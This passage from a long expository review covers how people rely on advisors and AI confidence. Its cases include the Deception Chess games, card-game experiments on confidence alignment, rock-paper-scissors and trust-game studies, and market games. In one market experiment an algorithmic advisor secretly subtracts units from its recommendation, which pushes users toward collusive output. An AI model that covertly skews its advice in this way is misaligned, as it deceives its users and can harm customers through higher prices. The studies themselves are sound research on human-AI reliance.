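In 2023, a few members of the forum LessWrong tried a version of the experiment with human advisors. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game. A player, Alex, faced the chess program Komodo 12 with help from three better players. Zane was honest, while the other two, Aphyer and Adam, were secretly trying to make Alex lose. All four discussed the moves in a group chat for about two and a half hours. Alex knew there was deception but not who was responsible.

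Alex won, but at the end he thought there was a 70% chance that the honest advisor was Aphyer, who was one of the liars. Aphyer had planned to be almost entirely honest at first, build trust and betray Alex later, but Komodo played so badly that the game ended before the betrayal. By then Alex trusted Aphyer enough to play one of Aphyer's suggestions without waiting for the others' comments.

At one point, Zane recommended an active queen move. Aphyer also thought it was the best move and, to steer Alex away from it, pretended to worry that the queen might get trapped. Alex chose a quieter move. When the players later checked the position with an engine, they found that the queen really could have been trapped, so Aphyer's lie had saved Alex from what may have been a losing blunder. By an outcome-based standard, Alex relied on Aphyer appropriately, but only by luck. Suspicion also hurt Alex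 later in the game, when Zane suggested giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning position and Alex declined because it looked like a trick.

Alex generally judged the moves instead of trying to work out who was lying. He treated agreement among all three advisors as strong evidence for a move and avoided positions that looked risky. He found it much easier to tell whether a suggested move was good than to think of one himself, and he believed he played better than he would have alone. This approach can work against a hostile advisor whose traps the player can see. Alex was not far below his advisors in skill, and he doubted the approach would work across a larger gap.

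In a second game, the player lost. He was new to chess and sometimes confused by the notation, and his advisors were far stronger than he was. With time running short, a dishonest advisor told him to capture a rook. The honest advisor insisted that this was a terrible blunder, but the player took the rook, lost his queen and was soon checkmated. He had correctly identified the advisor who suggested the capture as a liar, but had not realised that a second advisor was also lying.

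Zane never organised a third game. One win in two is compatible with a true chance of winning anywhere from about 1% to 99%. The games also differed in the player's experience, the advisors and the opponent, so they don't establish that the skill gap decided the results. They also don't establish whether the advice helped or harmed overall, because neither player faced the same program without advisors. Komodo gave away pawns in the first game for no apparent reason, and Alex might have beaten it alone.

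## A card game that tests how people use AI confidence

The advisors in Deception Chess recommended moves without saying how likely the moves were to be right. Many AI systems attach a probability to each answer, and the obvious rule for users is to follow the AI more when its confidence is higher. Designers usually try to calibrate these probabilities, so that answers rated at 70% are right 70% of the time.

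In 2022, Kailas Vodrahalli and co-authors found that people sometimes made better decisions with uncalibrated AI confidence values than with calibrated ones. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) offered an explanation in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*. In their model, a person makes a yes-or-no decision using her own confidence that something is true and the AI's confidence. If a doctor would treat a patient when she and the AI both put the chance of benefit at 70%, she should also treat when both put it at 80%, other things being equal. Under a rule of this kind, higher confidence from either of them never makes her less likely to treat. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that in infinitely many situations, every such rule falls short of the best possible one, even when the AI is perfectly calibrated.

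### A table that defeats the natural rule

Suppose a player guesses whether a card is red or black in each of 300 rounds. Her estimate of the chance of red is either 33% or 67%, and the AI's estimate is 20%, 50% or 80%.

| | AI: 20% | AI: 50% | AI: 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player: 33%** | 20 red in 100 rounds | 30 red in 50 rounds | no rounds |
| **Player: 67%** | no rounds | 20 red in 50 rounds | 80 red in 100 rounds |

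The AI is perfectly calibrated, since the card is red in 20, 50 and 80 rounds in its three columns of 100 rounds each. The player is calibrated too, since the card is red in 50 of the 150 rounds where she gives 33% and in 100 of the 150 where she gives 67%.

The best rule is to guess black when the AI gives 20%, red when it gives 80%, and the opposite of her own opinion when it gives 50%. This wins 80 + 30 + 30 + 80 = 220 rounds. But no rule that rises with both confidences can do this, because if it picks red when she gives 33%, it must also pick red when she gives 67% and the AI's figure is the same. In the middle column, a rising rule does best by always guessing the same colour, which wins 50 rounds there and 210 in all. Most people would probably follow their own opinion when the AI gives 50%. That wins only 40 rounds in the middle column and 200 in all, the same as she would win without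 the AI.

The AI's 50% is an average of rounds where the true probability is 60% and rounds where it is 40%, and she is more confident in the 40% rounds. A better AI would not necessarily solve this problem, because a person's opinion may depend on things the AI can't observe. The theorem therefore applies even to an AI whose confidence equals the true probability given everything it can observe.

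Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a decision-maker rational if her rule rises with both her own confidence and the AI's. This is reasonable for someone who knows only that both figures are informative. Someone who had seen the table would be foolish to keep such a rule, and should drop it under the expectation-based standard.

### Measuring confidence alignment

To measure how badly two sets of confidences fit together, take any two situations in which both the person's and the AI's confidence are at least as high in the second as in the first. The outcome should then be at least as likely in the second. The maximum alignment error is the largest amount by which it is less likely:

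maximum alignment error = max [Pr(red | *h*, *a*) − Pr(red | *h*′, *a*′)], over all *h* ≤ *h*′ and *a* ≤ *a*′

Here *h* and *h*′ are the player's confidence in red in the two situations, and *a* and *a*′ are the AI's. The worst pair in the table is in the middle column, where the chance of red falls from 0.6 to 0.4 as the player's confidence rises, so the error is 0.2. An error of zero means perfect confidence alignment.

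Under perfect alignment, some rising rule is always optimal. Otherwise, the alignment error limits how much worse the best rising rule can do than the optimal rule. If a correct guess is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the theorem caps this loss at 2.5 times the error, or 0.5 per round in the table. The actual loss there is 10 correct guesses in 300 rounds, about 0.03 per round, so a large alignment error can lead to only a small loss.

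Perfect alignment also doesn't make every sensible-looking rule a good one. Suppose a player and an AI each put the chance of red at either 80% or 40%. Both give 80% in 100 rounds, and the card is always red. Both give 40% in 50 rounds, and the card is red in 20 of them. In another 50 rounds, the player gives 80% and the AI 40%, and in the last 50 it is the reverse. The card is red in 20 rounds of each of these sets. Both are calibrated, and either would win 180 of the 250 rounds alone. A player who follows whichever is more confident wins only 170, because they guess red in all 100 rounds where the forecasts differ. A player who guesses red only when both give 80% wins 190. Under this rule, raising either forecast never changes a guess away from red. But to choose it, a player would need to know how often the card is red for each combination of forecasts.

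Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that this difficulty is general. Any fixed rule for turning calibrated forecasts into a guess will sometimes do worse than the least accurate forecaster, unless it always defers to the same forecaster except when another is completely certain. Even 95% confidence is not enough to justify switching, because a forecaster who is calibrated overall may be far from calibrated in the cases where the other disagrees.

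### Twenty-one cards out of 65

*Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested the idea on 703 people recruited online. Of these, 302 provided data to adjust the AI, and the other 401 were randomly split into four groups of about 100.

Each player played 24 rounds. In each round, the computer showed 21 of the 65 red and black cards in a pile and drew one at random from the pile. The player stated her confidence that the drawn card was red and guessed its colour. She then saw the AI's confidence and could revise both answers. A correct final guess won a point and a wrong one lost a point, and each point was worth £0.12 at the end. Players saw the drawn card after every round.

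The experimenters chose the piles so that the AI's confidence would be calibrated. They matched each of the AI's 12 possible confidence values with two piles, one with more red cards than the value implied and one with fewer by the same number. For example, a confidence of 6/13, or 46%, corresponds to 30 red cards in a pile of 65. If the two piles held 20 and 40 red cards, the AI's confidence would be wrong for each pile but right on average.

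To change the confidence alignment, they kept the AI the same and biased which 21 cards the player saw. In the misaligned group, the selection favored black cards by odds of 4 to 1 when a pile had more red than the AI's value implied, and favored red cards by the same odds when it had less. The player would then typically see about 7 red cards from the pile with 40 red cards and about 12 from the pile with 20. The AI gives 46% for both piles, so a player who sees more red has reason to think red is more likely when it is actually less likely, as in the middle column of the table.

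A second group saw a sample with the opposite bias, which exaggerated the difference between the two piles, and a third saw a fair sample. The fourth saw the same kinds of cards as the misaligned group, but with adjusted AI confidence.

| Cards shown | AI confidence | Maximum alignment error | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| fair sample | original | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| biased away from the AI's value | original | 0.10 | 0.090 |
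| biased towards the AI's value | original | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| biased towards the AI's value | adjusted | 0.12 | 0.033 |

Among the three groups with the original AI, the group with the best measured calibration had the worst alignment, so someone choosing between these AI systems by calibration alone would have picked the one that fitted its users' confidence least well.

### What the players did

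On average, players behaved as the theory assumes. They were more likely to end up guessing red when their own confidence in red was higher, and also when the AI's was.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez scored each guess by whether it matched the majority colour of the whole pile, so nobody lost credit for an unlucky draw. This is still stricter than the expectation-based standard, because no player could see the whole pile. When the first guess was wrong, players in the two better-aligned groups ended up with the right colour at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the misaligned group. When the first guess was right, they kept it 1 or 2 points less often.

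These differences partly cancel out. For example, if 75 of 100 first guesses were right, a gain of 15 points on the 25 wrong ones and a loss of 2 points on the 75 right ones would add only about 2 correct guesses.

The theorem doesn't explain the 15 points very well. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculated how well players could have done with the best rising rule, and this hardly differed between the groups. The groups differed more in how well their final guesses actually did. So players in the misaligned group had good rising rules available, but either did not find them or did not use them.

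Much of the gap probably came from how often the AI and the player were wrong together. In the misaligned group, a player who faced the pile with 40 red cards would see mostly black and guess black. The AI's 46% also pointed to black, so nothing prompted her to reconsider. In the group with the opposite bias, she would see about 18 red cards from the same pile and guess correctly. The cards she saw would mislead her in other piles, where the AI favored the right color and could correct her. Someone who followed the AI every time would therefore also have corrected more wrong first guesses in that group. This would also explain the small loss after right first guesses, since the AI there tended to be wrong when the player had been right.

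The results therefore reflect the information people received more than their skill in reading it. In the misaligned group, first guesses had an expected accuracy of 66.2%, compared with 68.6% for the best possible guesses from the visible cards. These players were using their cards almost as well as they could, and random assignment makes it unlikely that they were more careless than the others. An experimenter who saw only their final answers might have found a large discrimination loss and blamed the players, although the loss arose because the advice was badly matched to what they already knew.

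Players also had little chance of discovering the mismatch. They read in the instructions that the AI saw every card in the pile but might be inaccurate because of unknown errors. In fact, the AI's confidence carried about as much information as 13 cards, fewer than the 21 that players saw themselves. Players did not know how that confidence was produced or which group they were in.

Guessing the colour of a card requires no expertise, and the AI gave no explanations. A doctor's confidence may reflect years of cases, and she may be able to tell from an AI's explanation whether it has missed something she knows. The card game can't show whether poor alignment would do as much damage when people have expertise and explanations to draw on, or whether experts' confidence is often misaligned with an AI's.

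Some evidence comes from less artificial tasks. In their 2023 paper, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 predictions by 471 Americans, who dated paintings, detected sarcasm, recognised cities from photographs and guessed from census data whether someone earned over $50,000 a year. The AI's advice improved people's predictions in all four tasks. People with the AI did better than the AI alone only at recognising cities, the task with the best alignment. But there were only four tasks, and they differed in many ways besides alignment.

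### Adjusting the AI's confidence to the user

If the AI were given the player's confidence, it could show different figures to players with different opinions. In the table, it would replace 50% with 60% when the player gives 33%, and with 40% when she gives 67%. Its confidence would then be calibrated separately at each level of the player's confidence, which statisticians call multicalibration. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that this is enough to produce alignment.

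They applied this method in the fourth group, using data from the 302 additional players. A program sorted those players' rounds into four levels of initial player confidence, and then into five levels of AI confidence. For each combination, it calculated the average share of red cards in the piles, which became the AI's new confidence. The maximum alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12.

Players in the fourth group matched the optimal guess about 2 percentage points more often than the misaligned group, both after wrong first guesses and after right ones. The evidence was strong for right first guesses but weak for wrong ones, where the probability that the adjustment had helped was only about 72% (odds of 2.59 to 1). This comparison tests alignment better than the one that produced the 15 points, because the two groups saw the same kinds of cards and only the AI's confidence differed. Corvelo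 Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger effect from finer levels or more data but have not tested this.

The gain may also have been small because players gave their own opinions extra weight. A fully adjusted figure already takes account of the player's opinion, so she should act on that figure alone. If she averages it with her own estimate, much as Love and colleagues' participants did, she counts her opinion twice. In the table, a player who gives 33% and sees an adjusted 60% would arrive at 46.5% and still guess black, although red is more likely. She would win 200 rounds, no more than before the adjustment. Users of an adjusted AI would have to be told that it has already taken their view into account, which would give them good grounds for preemption.

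Adjustment also requires people to report their confidence accurately, before they see the AI's. An answer without a confidence level conveys much less. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, prove that existing methods for combining an AI's probabilities with a person's yes-or-no answer do not preserve the calibration of the person's judgement. The program in the card game learned from other players, so it would work better for someone whose 70% means what theirs did than for someone who is unusually cautious or bold.

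### Learning when to follow the AI

Players who don't know how their confidence relates to the AI's might learn it from experience. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) analyses how alignment affects the speed of learning. It measures regret, the total a learner loses over many rounds by not using the best rule from the start.

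Suppose the person's confidence has *H* levels, the AI's has *B* levels and there are *T* rounds. Without any assumption about alignment, every learner has some situation in which its regret grows at least in proportion to √(*H* × *B* × *T*), because learning about one combination of confidences may not help with the others. With the player's confidence sorted into four levels, the card game has 4 × 12 = 48 combinations, twice the number of rounds each person played.

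Under perfect alignment, the best rule is to guess red whenever the AI's confidence exceeds a threshold set by the person's own confidence level. She then has four thresholds to learn instead of 48 separate answers. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give a method whose regret grows at most in proportion to √(*H* × *T* × log *T*), however many levels the AI's confidence has.

They then ran simulated learners on the data from the card game and the four other tasks. Learners that looked for thresholds had lower regret than one that treated every combination of the person's and the AI's confidence separately, in all four card-game groups and in every task except the census one. The threshold learners succeeded even in the misaligned group because they need only part of perfect alignment. The chance of red has to rise with the AI's confidence when the person's confidence is held fixed, but it doesn't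 have to rise with the person's confidence. The table meets this condition. A learner could discover that an AI confidence of 50% is enough to choose red when the player's confidence is 33% but not when it is 67%, and so reach the optimal 220. In the census task, the chance of a high income did not rise reliably with the AI's confidence, so thresholds worked badly.

These learners were algorithms with perfect memories. They also saw the true outcome after every decision, whereas a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. The analysis also assumes that the AI stays the same, but many people use systems that change every few months.

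People can learn to correct for an AI's misleading confidence, within limits. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an AI's answer and confidence in 50 trials, asked whether the answer was right, and told them each time whether they had judged correctly. The AI was answering which colour had more dots, but the question had no correct answer, so people could beat chance only by learning what the confidence meant. When the AI was overconfident, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. When higher confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong, accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants in that condition never learned the pattern well, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions.

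The misaligned card game is probably even harder than Li and Steyvers' task. Their participants had to reverse their reading of one figure, which came from a machine. A player in the middle column of the table has to accept that her own opinion points the wrong way, but only when the AI is undecided.

Confidence values can also affect people's judgements after they stop using the AI. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells were cancerous, practised with an AI that was 94% accurate, and then continued without it. Some saw well-calibrated probabilities, mostly close to 0% or 100%. Others saw more cautious probabilities that understated the AI's accuracy. Only this second group became better calibrated, mainly by giving fewer extreme answers. They did not become clearly better than the others at telling the cells apart.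 The experiment did not test whether they also became better at deciding when to follow the AI.

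## Games against other people

In many games between people, such as Diplomacy, the best move depends on what others are about to do, whereas the colour of a drawn card doesn't depend on anyone's decisions. Advice in these games is a prediction of other people's behaviour, so it can be only as good as that behaviour is predictable.

In rock-paper-scissors, two players choose at the same moment. Rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper, and paper beats rock. Suppose a win is worth 2 points, a draw 1 and a loss 0. Against an opponent who picks each option at random a third of the time, every choice has an expected score of (2 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 1. No advice can raise this, and rejecting advice can't lower it. But suppose the opponent plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. The expected scores are then

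paper: 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.1

rock: 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.0

scissors: 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.9

An advisor that had detected this habit would recommend paper, which would earn 5 extra points over 50 rounds. The advantage would disappear as soon as the opponent noticed and changed strategy.

A player can also choose at random and expect 1 point a round, however clever her opponent is. So following an advisor is warranted here if she has reason to think it predicts the opponent better than chance and better than she does.

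### Rock-paper-scissors with an algorithm

In *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024), 176 people played rock-paper-scissors in sets of 50 rounds. Their advisor was a learning algorithm that had done well in a programming contest and then trained for about 10,000 rounds against people. It searched the opponent's earlier moves for patterns, such as repeating a choice after winning and changing it after losing.

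Everyone first played two sets without advice, one against another person and one against the algorithm. Half then played a set with the algorithm's advice against a person who had none. In another set, everyone had advice and played against a copy of the algorithm. In each round with advice, participants chose, saw the recommendation, and then kept or changed their choice. They earned €2 for a win and €1 for a draw in three randomly selected rounds of each set.

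When playing against people, participants rejected 50.2% of the advice that contradicted their first choice. Their reliance level was 49.8%, about the same as if they had tossed a coin. When the algorithm agreed with their first choice, they still changed it 6.1% of the time. They gained almost nothing from having an advisor, scoring an average of 50.13 points per set, where 50 is a tie. They won 47.7% of their sets and lost 50%.

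Participants who consistently accepted the advice raised their chance of winning a round from 30.8% to 35.2% and cut their chance of losing from 35.3% to 30.6%. Their average score rose from 0.955 to 1.046 points per round, or from about 48 to 52 points per 50-round set. Part of this gain comes from an unusually low starting point, because two unaided players average 1 point each per round. Compared with that average, participants who followed the advice scored about 2.3 more points per set, which gave them roughly a 60% chance of winning it. The algorithm did about as well when it played for itself, beating 59.7% of participants and losing to 33.5%.

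### What the algorithm's record warranted

If participants couldn't tell which recommendations would fail, they should have followed all of them. A reliance level of 50% was far too low by the expectation-based standard. But the mistake cost them little. If everyone could have scored 52.3 by always following, the average participant lost about 0.04 points a round, or 13 cents over the three paid rounds. Someone who enjoyed trying to outwit her opponent might willingly accept that loss.

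Participants also probably could not have known how good the advice was. Gill and colleagues told them only that professionals had programmed the algorithm for this game. Participants had played 50 rounds against it, and most had lost, which was some evidence in its favour. They could learn little from the advice itself, because a good recommendation in this game fails to win almost two times in three.

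Suppose a participant thinks she is equally likely to have this algorithm or a useless one whose advice wins, draws and loses equally often. The good algorithm's advice loses 30.6% of the time and the useless one's loses 33.3%, so a losing recommendation is 30.6 / 33.3 = 0.92 times as likely from the good algorithm as from the useless one. After five losing recommendations in a row, the probability that she has the good one falls only from 50% to 39%. By the usual statistical standards, she would need more than 1,000 rounds to establish that the algorithm was better than chance.

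Participants reacted to early results anyway. The more losing advice the algorithm gave in the first 20 rounds, the more of its later advice they rejected (a correlation of 0.31). For the first five rounds, the correlation was only 0.14, which could be due to chance. Winning advice had an effect sooner. The more of it participants received in the first five rounds, the less advice they later rejected (a correlation of −0.29). Early successes increased acceptance at least as quickly as early errors reduced it, so algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, does not explain the results on its own. How often participants' own first choices had won or lost made no clear difference.

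Gill and colleagues also looked at how each round affected the next. The table gives the share of contradicting advice that participants rejected, grouped by what they had done in the previous round and how it had turned out.

| Result of the previous round | After accepting advice | After rejecting advice |
|---|---|---|
| win | 15.5% | 79.0% |
| draw | 27.5% | 79.4% |
| loss | 37.1% | 58.0% |

People who had just rejected advice usually rejected it again, even after losing. This is partly because some people reject most advice and others reject little. But when Gill and colleagues compared each participant's rounds only with her other rounds, she was still more likely to reject advice after rejecting it and winning or drawing than after accepting it and drawing. The same was true after rejecting it and losing, unless she saw that the advice would have won.

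Participants' reaction to draws is hard to justify. If a player rejects advice and draws, the advice would have either won or lost, so she cannot tell whose judgement is better without checking which. Participants nevertheless treated a draw like a win. A player who rejects advice and loses can be certain that the advice was better than her own choice, since it would have won or drawn. Yet participants who saw that it would only have drawn tended to keep rejecting advice. Gill and colleagues conclude that people judged the algorithm more strictly than they judged themselves.

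Participants rejected 43.9% of all advice when playing against the copy of the algorithm, compared with 35.2% when playing against people. These figures are lower than 50.2% because they include advice that agreed with the participant's first choice. Gill and colleagues suggest that participants saw little point in advice that could only bring them level with their opponent. But the algorithm had already beaten six in ten of them, so most would have gained from drawing level.

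### Investing with a stranger

*Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) reports an experiment in which people received advice in a modified trust game, a standard economic experiment about relying on strangers. *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbeil and Grützner, 2023), by the same team, sets out the rules. A player meets a new partner each round and either keeps her money or hands all of it over. If she hands it over, the experimenters triple it, and the partner returns half or keeps everything. She receives a recommendation in only one round, whereas participants in the rock-paper-scissors experiment received advice in every round. The recommendation is based on her new partner's earlier decisions and appears to come either from an expert or from an AI, a GPT language model.

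Suppose the player has €10, and let *p* be the probability that her partner will return half. If she invests, she gets €15 with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. A player who wants only to maximise her expected earnings should invest if

15*p* > 10, or *p* > 2/3

If her partner returned the money in three of four earlier rounds, she could estimate *p* by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, a common method when there are so few cases. This gives (3 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 2/3, which is exactly the threshold, so it would be reasonable to let a second opinion decide.

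Klingbeil and colleagues found that just knowing that advice came from an AI led people to over-rely on it, following it even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment. They also followed it more often than human advice, including an expert's, according to a summary in Voorter's *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (2026), a bachelor's thesis that used a simpler version of the game.

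Following the AI often led to inefficient results for the player and had undesirable effects on other people. Under the 2023 rules, if an AI wrongly warns the player against a partner who would have returned half, she ends up with €10 instead of €15 and the partner gets nothing instead of €15, so the partner loses three times as much as she does. If the AI wrongly recommends investing, she loses €10 and the partner gains €30.

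A player who cares about her partner should be more willing to invest. If she values a euro for the partner as much as 20 cents for herself, investing is worth 15 + 3 = 18 to her when the partner returns half and 6 when the partner keeps everything. If *p* is the probability that the partner returns half, she should invest when 18*p* + 6(1 − *p*) > 10, that is, when *p* is above one third. Someone who hands money to a partner who seems unreliable may therefore be acting out of generosity and not misplaced trust.

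### Intuition as a benchmark

Schreck and colleagues treat willingness to follow counterintuitive advice as a sign of overtrust. Players receive advice only once, so they have no experience suggesting it is more reliable than their own judgement, and they should reject it at least when it is most counterintuitive. Schreck and colleagues planned to identify those cases using players' stated intuitions and the choices of a control group that saw the same histories without advice.

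Following advice against an intuition is a mistake only if the intuition deserves more weight than the advice. Suppose the AI recommends investing with 80% of the partners who would return half and with 40% of those who would keep everything. A recommendation to invest is then twice as likely when the partner would return half, so it doubles the odds of a return. A player who had put the chance of a return at 60% (odds of 1.5 to 1) should raise it to 75% (3 to 1). Her intuition was to keep the money, but she should now invest. A second player, who had put the chance at 20%, should raise it only to 33% and still keep the money. Schreck and colleagues' criterion would count both players as over-relying if they followed the advice, even though following it was the better choice for the first player.

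This example assumes that the advice adds information to the player's own estimate. In the experiment, the AI based its advice on the partner's history, which the player could also see, so it could help her only by interpreting that history better than she did. She had no particular evidence that it would. It is therefore plausible that players relied too much on the advice when it was most counterintuitive. When it was less so, that conclusion needs more support, because neither the player nor the experimenters can assume that her first impression of a stranger is more accurate than the advice.

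The partners' decisions could provide that support. For cases where a player's intuition was to keep the money and the AI advised investing it, researchers could count how often the partners returned the money. If they did so more than two thirds of the time, the AI's advice was better for a player who cared only about money. If they did so less often, her intuition was better. Comparing advisors can't settle whether people rely too much on the AI, because people who follow it more than an equally accurate expert may instead be relying too little on the expert.

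Voorter found no difference between advisors. In this version, 71 people, nearly all of them young women studying psychology, saw a partner's last three moves and a recommendation that supposedly came from ChatGPT or from another participant. They followed about 41–42% of the advice from each source. This is weak evidence against the original result, because the human advisor was not an expert and, unlike in the original, ChatGPT's advice came without reasons.

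### The Diner's Dilemma

The U.S. Army's press release *Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice* (2019) reported that two thirds of people's decisions in a game disagreed with an AI's suggestions, regardless of how many errors the AI made. The Army's research laboratory and the University of California, Santa Barbara, ran the experiment, which Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019) describe in *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*.

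A player repeatedly eats out with two companions, and they always split the bill equally. Each orders a cheap hotdog or an expensive lobster, and the player earns points for the value of her meal:

| | Player orders hotdog | Player orders lobster |
|---|---|---|
| both companions order hotdogs | 20 | 24 |
| one companion orders a hotdog | 12 | 17.14 |
| both companions order lobsters | 8.57 | 13.33 |

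In any single round, the player earns more points by ordering lobster. But her companions, which were computer programs, tended to copy her previous order, so ordering hotdogs could earn her more in later rounds. How much more depended on how reliably they copied her. If each companion answers a hotdog with a hotdog 80% of the time and a lobster with a hotdog 20% of the time, always ordering hotdogs earns about 17 points a round and always ordering lobster about 15. If those rates are 50% and 10%, always ordering hotdogs earns 13.1 points and always ordering lobster 14.1. The AI advisor, called the Dining Guru, estimated the rates from earlier rounds and recommended the dish with the higher expected value.

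Schaffer and colleagues recruited 529 people online, who each played three games of 55 to 60 rounds. On average, they followed the Dining Guru in 33% of rounds and chose the better dish in 59%. The Guru recommended the better dish in 78% of rounds in its best version, and in 68% and 60% in two versions with deliberate errors. The average participant would have done at least as well by following any of the three. The Army called the best version flawless, which was true only by the expectation-based standard. That version was wrong in 22% of rounds, mostly early ones, when it had little data on the companions' behaviour.

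The figure of two thirds probably includes many rounds in which people never saw the advice. Participants had to move the mouse over the Guru to see a recommendation, and they received $3 whatever they scored, so they had no financial reason to make the effort. There were only two dishes, so someone who ignored the Guru would still have ordered what it recommended about half the time. The lower rate of 33% suggests that rounds in which people didn't look were counted as departures from the advice.

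Participants who said beforehand that they knew this kind of game followed the Guru less, made slightly fewer good choices, and did worse on a test of the rules. Yet they reported trusting the Guru more than other participants did. Explaining the recommendations increased reliance only among people who said they knew least about such games, from about 30% to 40%.

### Why the results differ

Participants rejected half of the advice that contradicted them in rock-paper-scissors and seemed to neglect advice in the Diner's Dilemma, but in the trust game they followed it against their own judgement. The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. Schaffer and colleagues' figure of 33% for the Diner's Dilemma covers all rounds, probably including those in which nobody asked for advice. Gill and colleagues' figure of 49.8% for rock-paper-scissors covers only cases where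 the advice contradicted the participant. In the trust game, Klingbeil and colleagues focused on advice that people had reason to doubt.

Repetition may also matter, because rock-paper-scissors players constantly see good advice fail, while someone who gets a single recommendation has no chance to see the advisor fail first. But these failures were probably not the main reason participants rejected advice, since rejections barely increased during the set, from 49.0% of contradicting advice in the first 25 rounds to 51.3% in the last 25. Participants seem to have formed their attitude earlier, perhaps while playing against the algorithm.

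Familiarity had opposite effects in the two repeated games. People relied more on the rock-paper-scissors algorithm if they rated themselves as good at strategy games or were more familiar with algorithms in general. In the Diner's Dilemma, people who claimed to know the game relied less on the AI. Few people have heard of this game, and those who claimed to know it did worse on the test, so they may have overestimated themselves. Gill and colleagues also asked their questions after the games, when participants already knew how they had done.

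The kind of advisor may matter too. The algorithm in rock-paper-scissors recommended a symbol without giving a reason, while ChatGPT explained its advice in the trust game. But language models don't always have an advantage over human advisors. In *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (2024), players in three other economic games preferred human advice to advice from generative AI and were more willing to pay for it. They also cooperated more and gave away more money after receiving human advice. None of these experiments varied repetition, familiarity and the kind of advisor together, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

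### When other players have advisors too

In the rock-paper-scissors experiment, the human opponents had no advice. When opponents do have advice, a player also has to predict how they will use it. *Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two games in which participants ran competing firms.

In the first, 107 people played ten rounds in groups of three that changed every round. Each player set a price between 10 and 100. Whoever set the lowest price won that many points, and the others won nothing. An algorithm recommended prices averaging 55. If a player expects both rivals to charge 55, she should charge 54, and if they have worked this out too, she should charge 53. The same reasoning leads down to 10, the only price at which no one can gain by changing alone. The advice can therefore help a player predict what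 rivals will do, even though following it would be a mistake.

Participants seem to have treated the advice as a rough upper limit. Those who each received their own recommendation started with prices about 7 points higher than those of people without advice, though the evidence for this difference was borderline. Their prices then fell steadily further below the advice. They charged more than the algorithm recommended in only 3.6% of decisions. When Rebholz and colleagues randomly shuffled the recommendations between rounds, prices exceeded them 10.8% of the time, so participants had not been ignoring the advice.

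In the second game, 129 people played 25 rounds in fixed groups of three and chose how much to produce. The more they produced in total, the lower the price:

profit = own quantity × (99 − total quantity)

If each of the three firms produces 24.75 units, each earns about 613 points, and none can earn more by changing only its own output. If each produces 16.5 units, each earns about 817 points, but any one of them could earn more by producing extra. Some participants had an advisor that calculated the most profitable response to their rivals' previous quantities and secretly subtracted 8.25 units from the result.

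Whether a player gains by following this advice depends on whether her rivals follow similar advice, which she can only guess. If her rivals each produce 24.75 units, she earns 68 fewer points per round by following it. But if all three firms follow it, each produces about 20.6 units and earns about 766 points.

Players with the biased advisor produced less as the game went on, though they did not move steadily closer to its recommendations. By the end, the trend in their profits had reached roughly 700 points a round, compared with 600 for players given unbiased individual advice and 430 for players given no advice. Such advice can be worth following for everyone who receives it, but in a real market customers would pay for these profits through higher prices. Rebholz and colleagues compare the result with RealPage, whose software allegedly helped American landlords raise rents in step.

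Other people's AI advisors can affect even players who have none. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) told some participants, who could not use AI themselves, that others in their group of four might use it. In one game, each person had 20 tokens to keep or put into a shared fund. Every token in the fund paid 0.4 coins to each of the four, so contributing cost the giver money but benefited the group. Average contributions were 9.53 tokens when nobody could use AI and 7.39 when others might.

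In a second game, participants divided 20 hours between a private project and a joint one, whose success depended on whoever worked on it least. Any hour spent on the joint project above that minimum was wasted. Participants put 10.4 hours into the joint project when others might use AI, compared with 12.62 when nobody could, and they also expected less effort from the others. Atella-Suri and Kube had thought that AI might instead help, by making it clearer to its users that everyone gains if all work hard.

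The evidence on this point is mixed. Atella-Suri and Kube report that Shen and co-authors (2025) gave some players an AI assistant in a trust game and a prisoner's dilemma and found no significant change in cooperation. However, players without an assistant saw their assisted partners as more competitive and less warm. In a game like the one with the joint project, the best response to a lazy partner is to do no more than they do. If an AI predicts low effort and advises everyone to match it, the prediction may come true only because people followed the advice.

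## Judgement tasks with known answers

Some questions, such as whether a used car is overpriced, have answers that don't depend on what another player does next. Advice on these questions is already right or wrong when the AI gives it, so a researcher who knows the answer can grade every decision to follow or reject the advice. Experimenters have tested AI advice on many such questions, including whether two photographs show the same man and which of three people is telling the truth.

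### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named a pattern in their forecasting experiments "algorithm aversion". Participants chose whether their pay would depend on the forecasts of a statistical model or those of a person, often themselves. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, chose it less often than those who hadn't, even when they had also seen it do better than the person.

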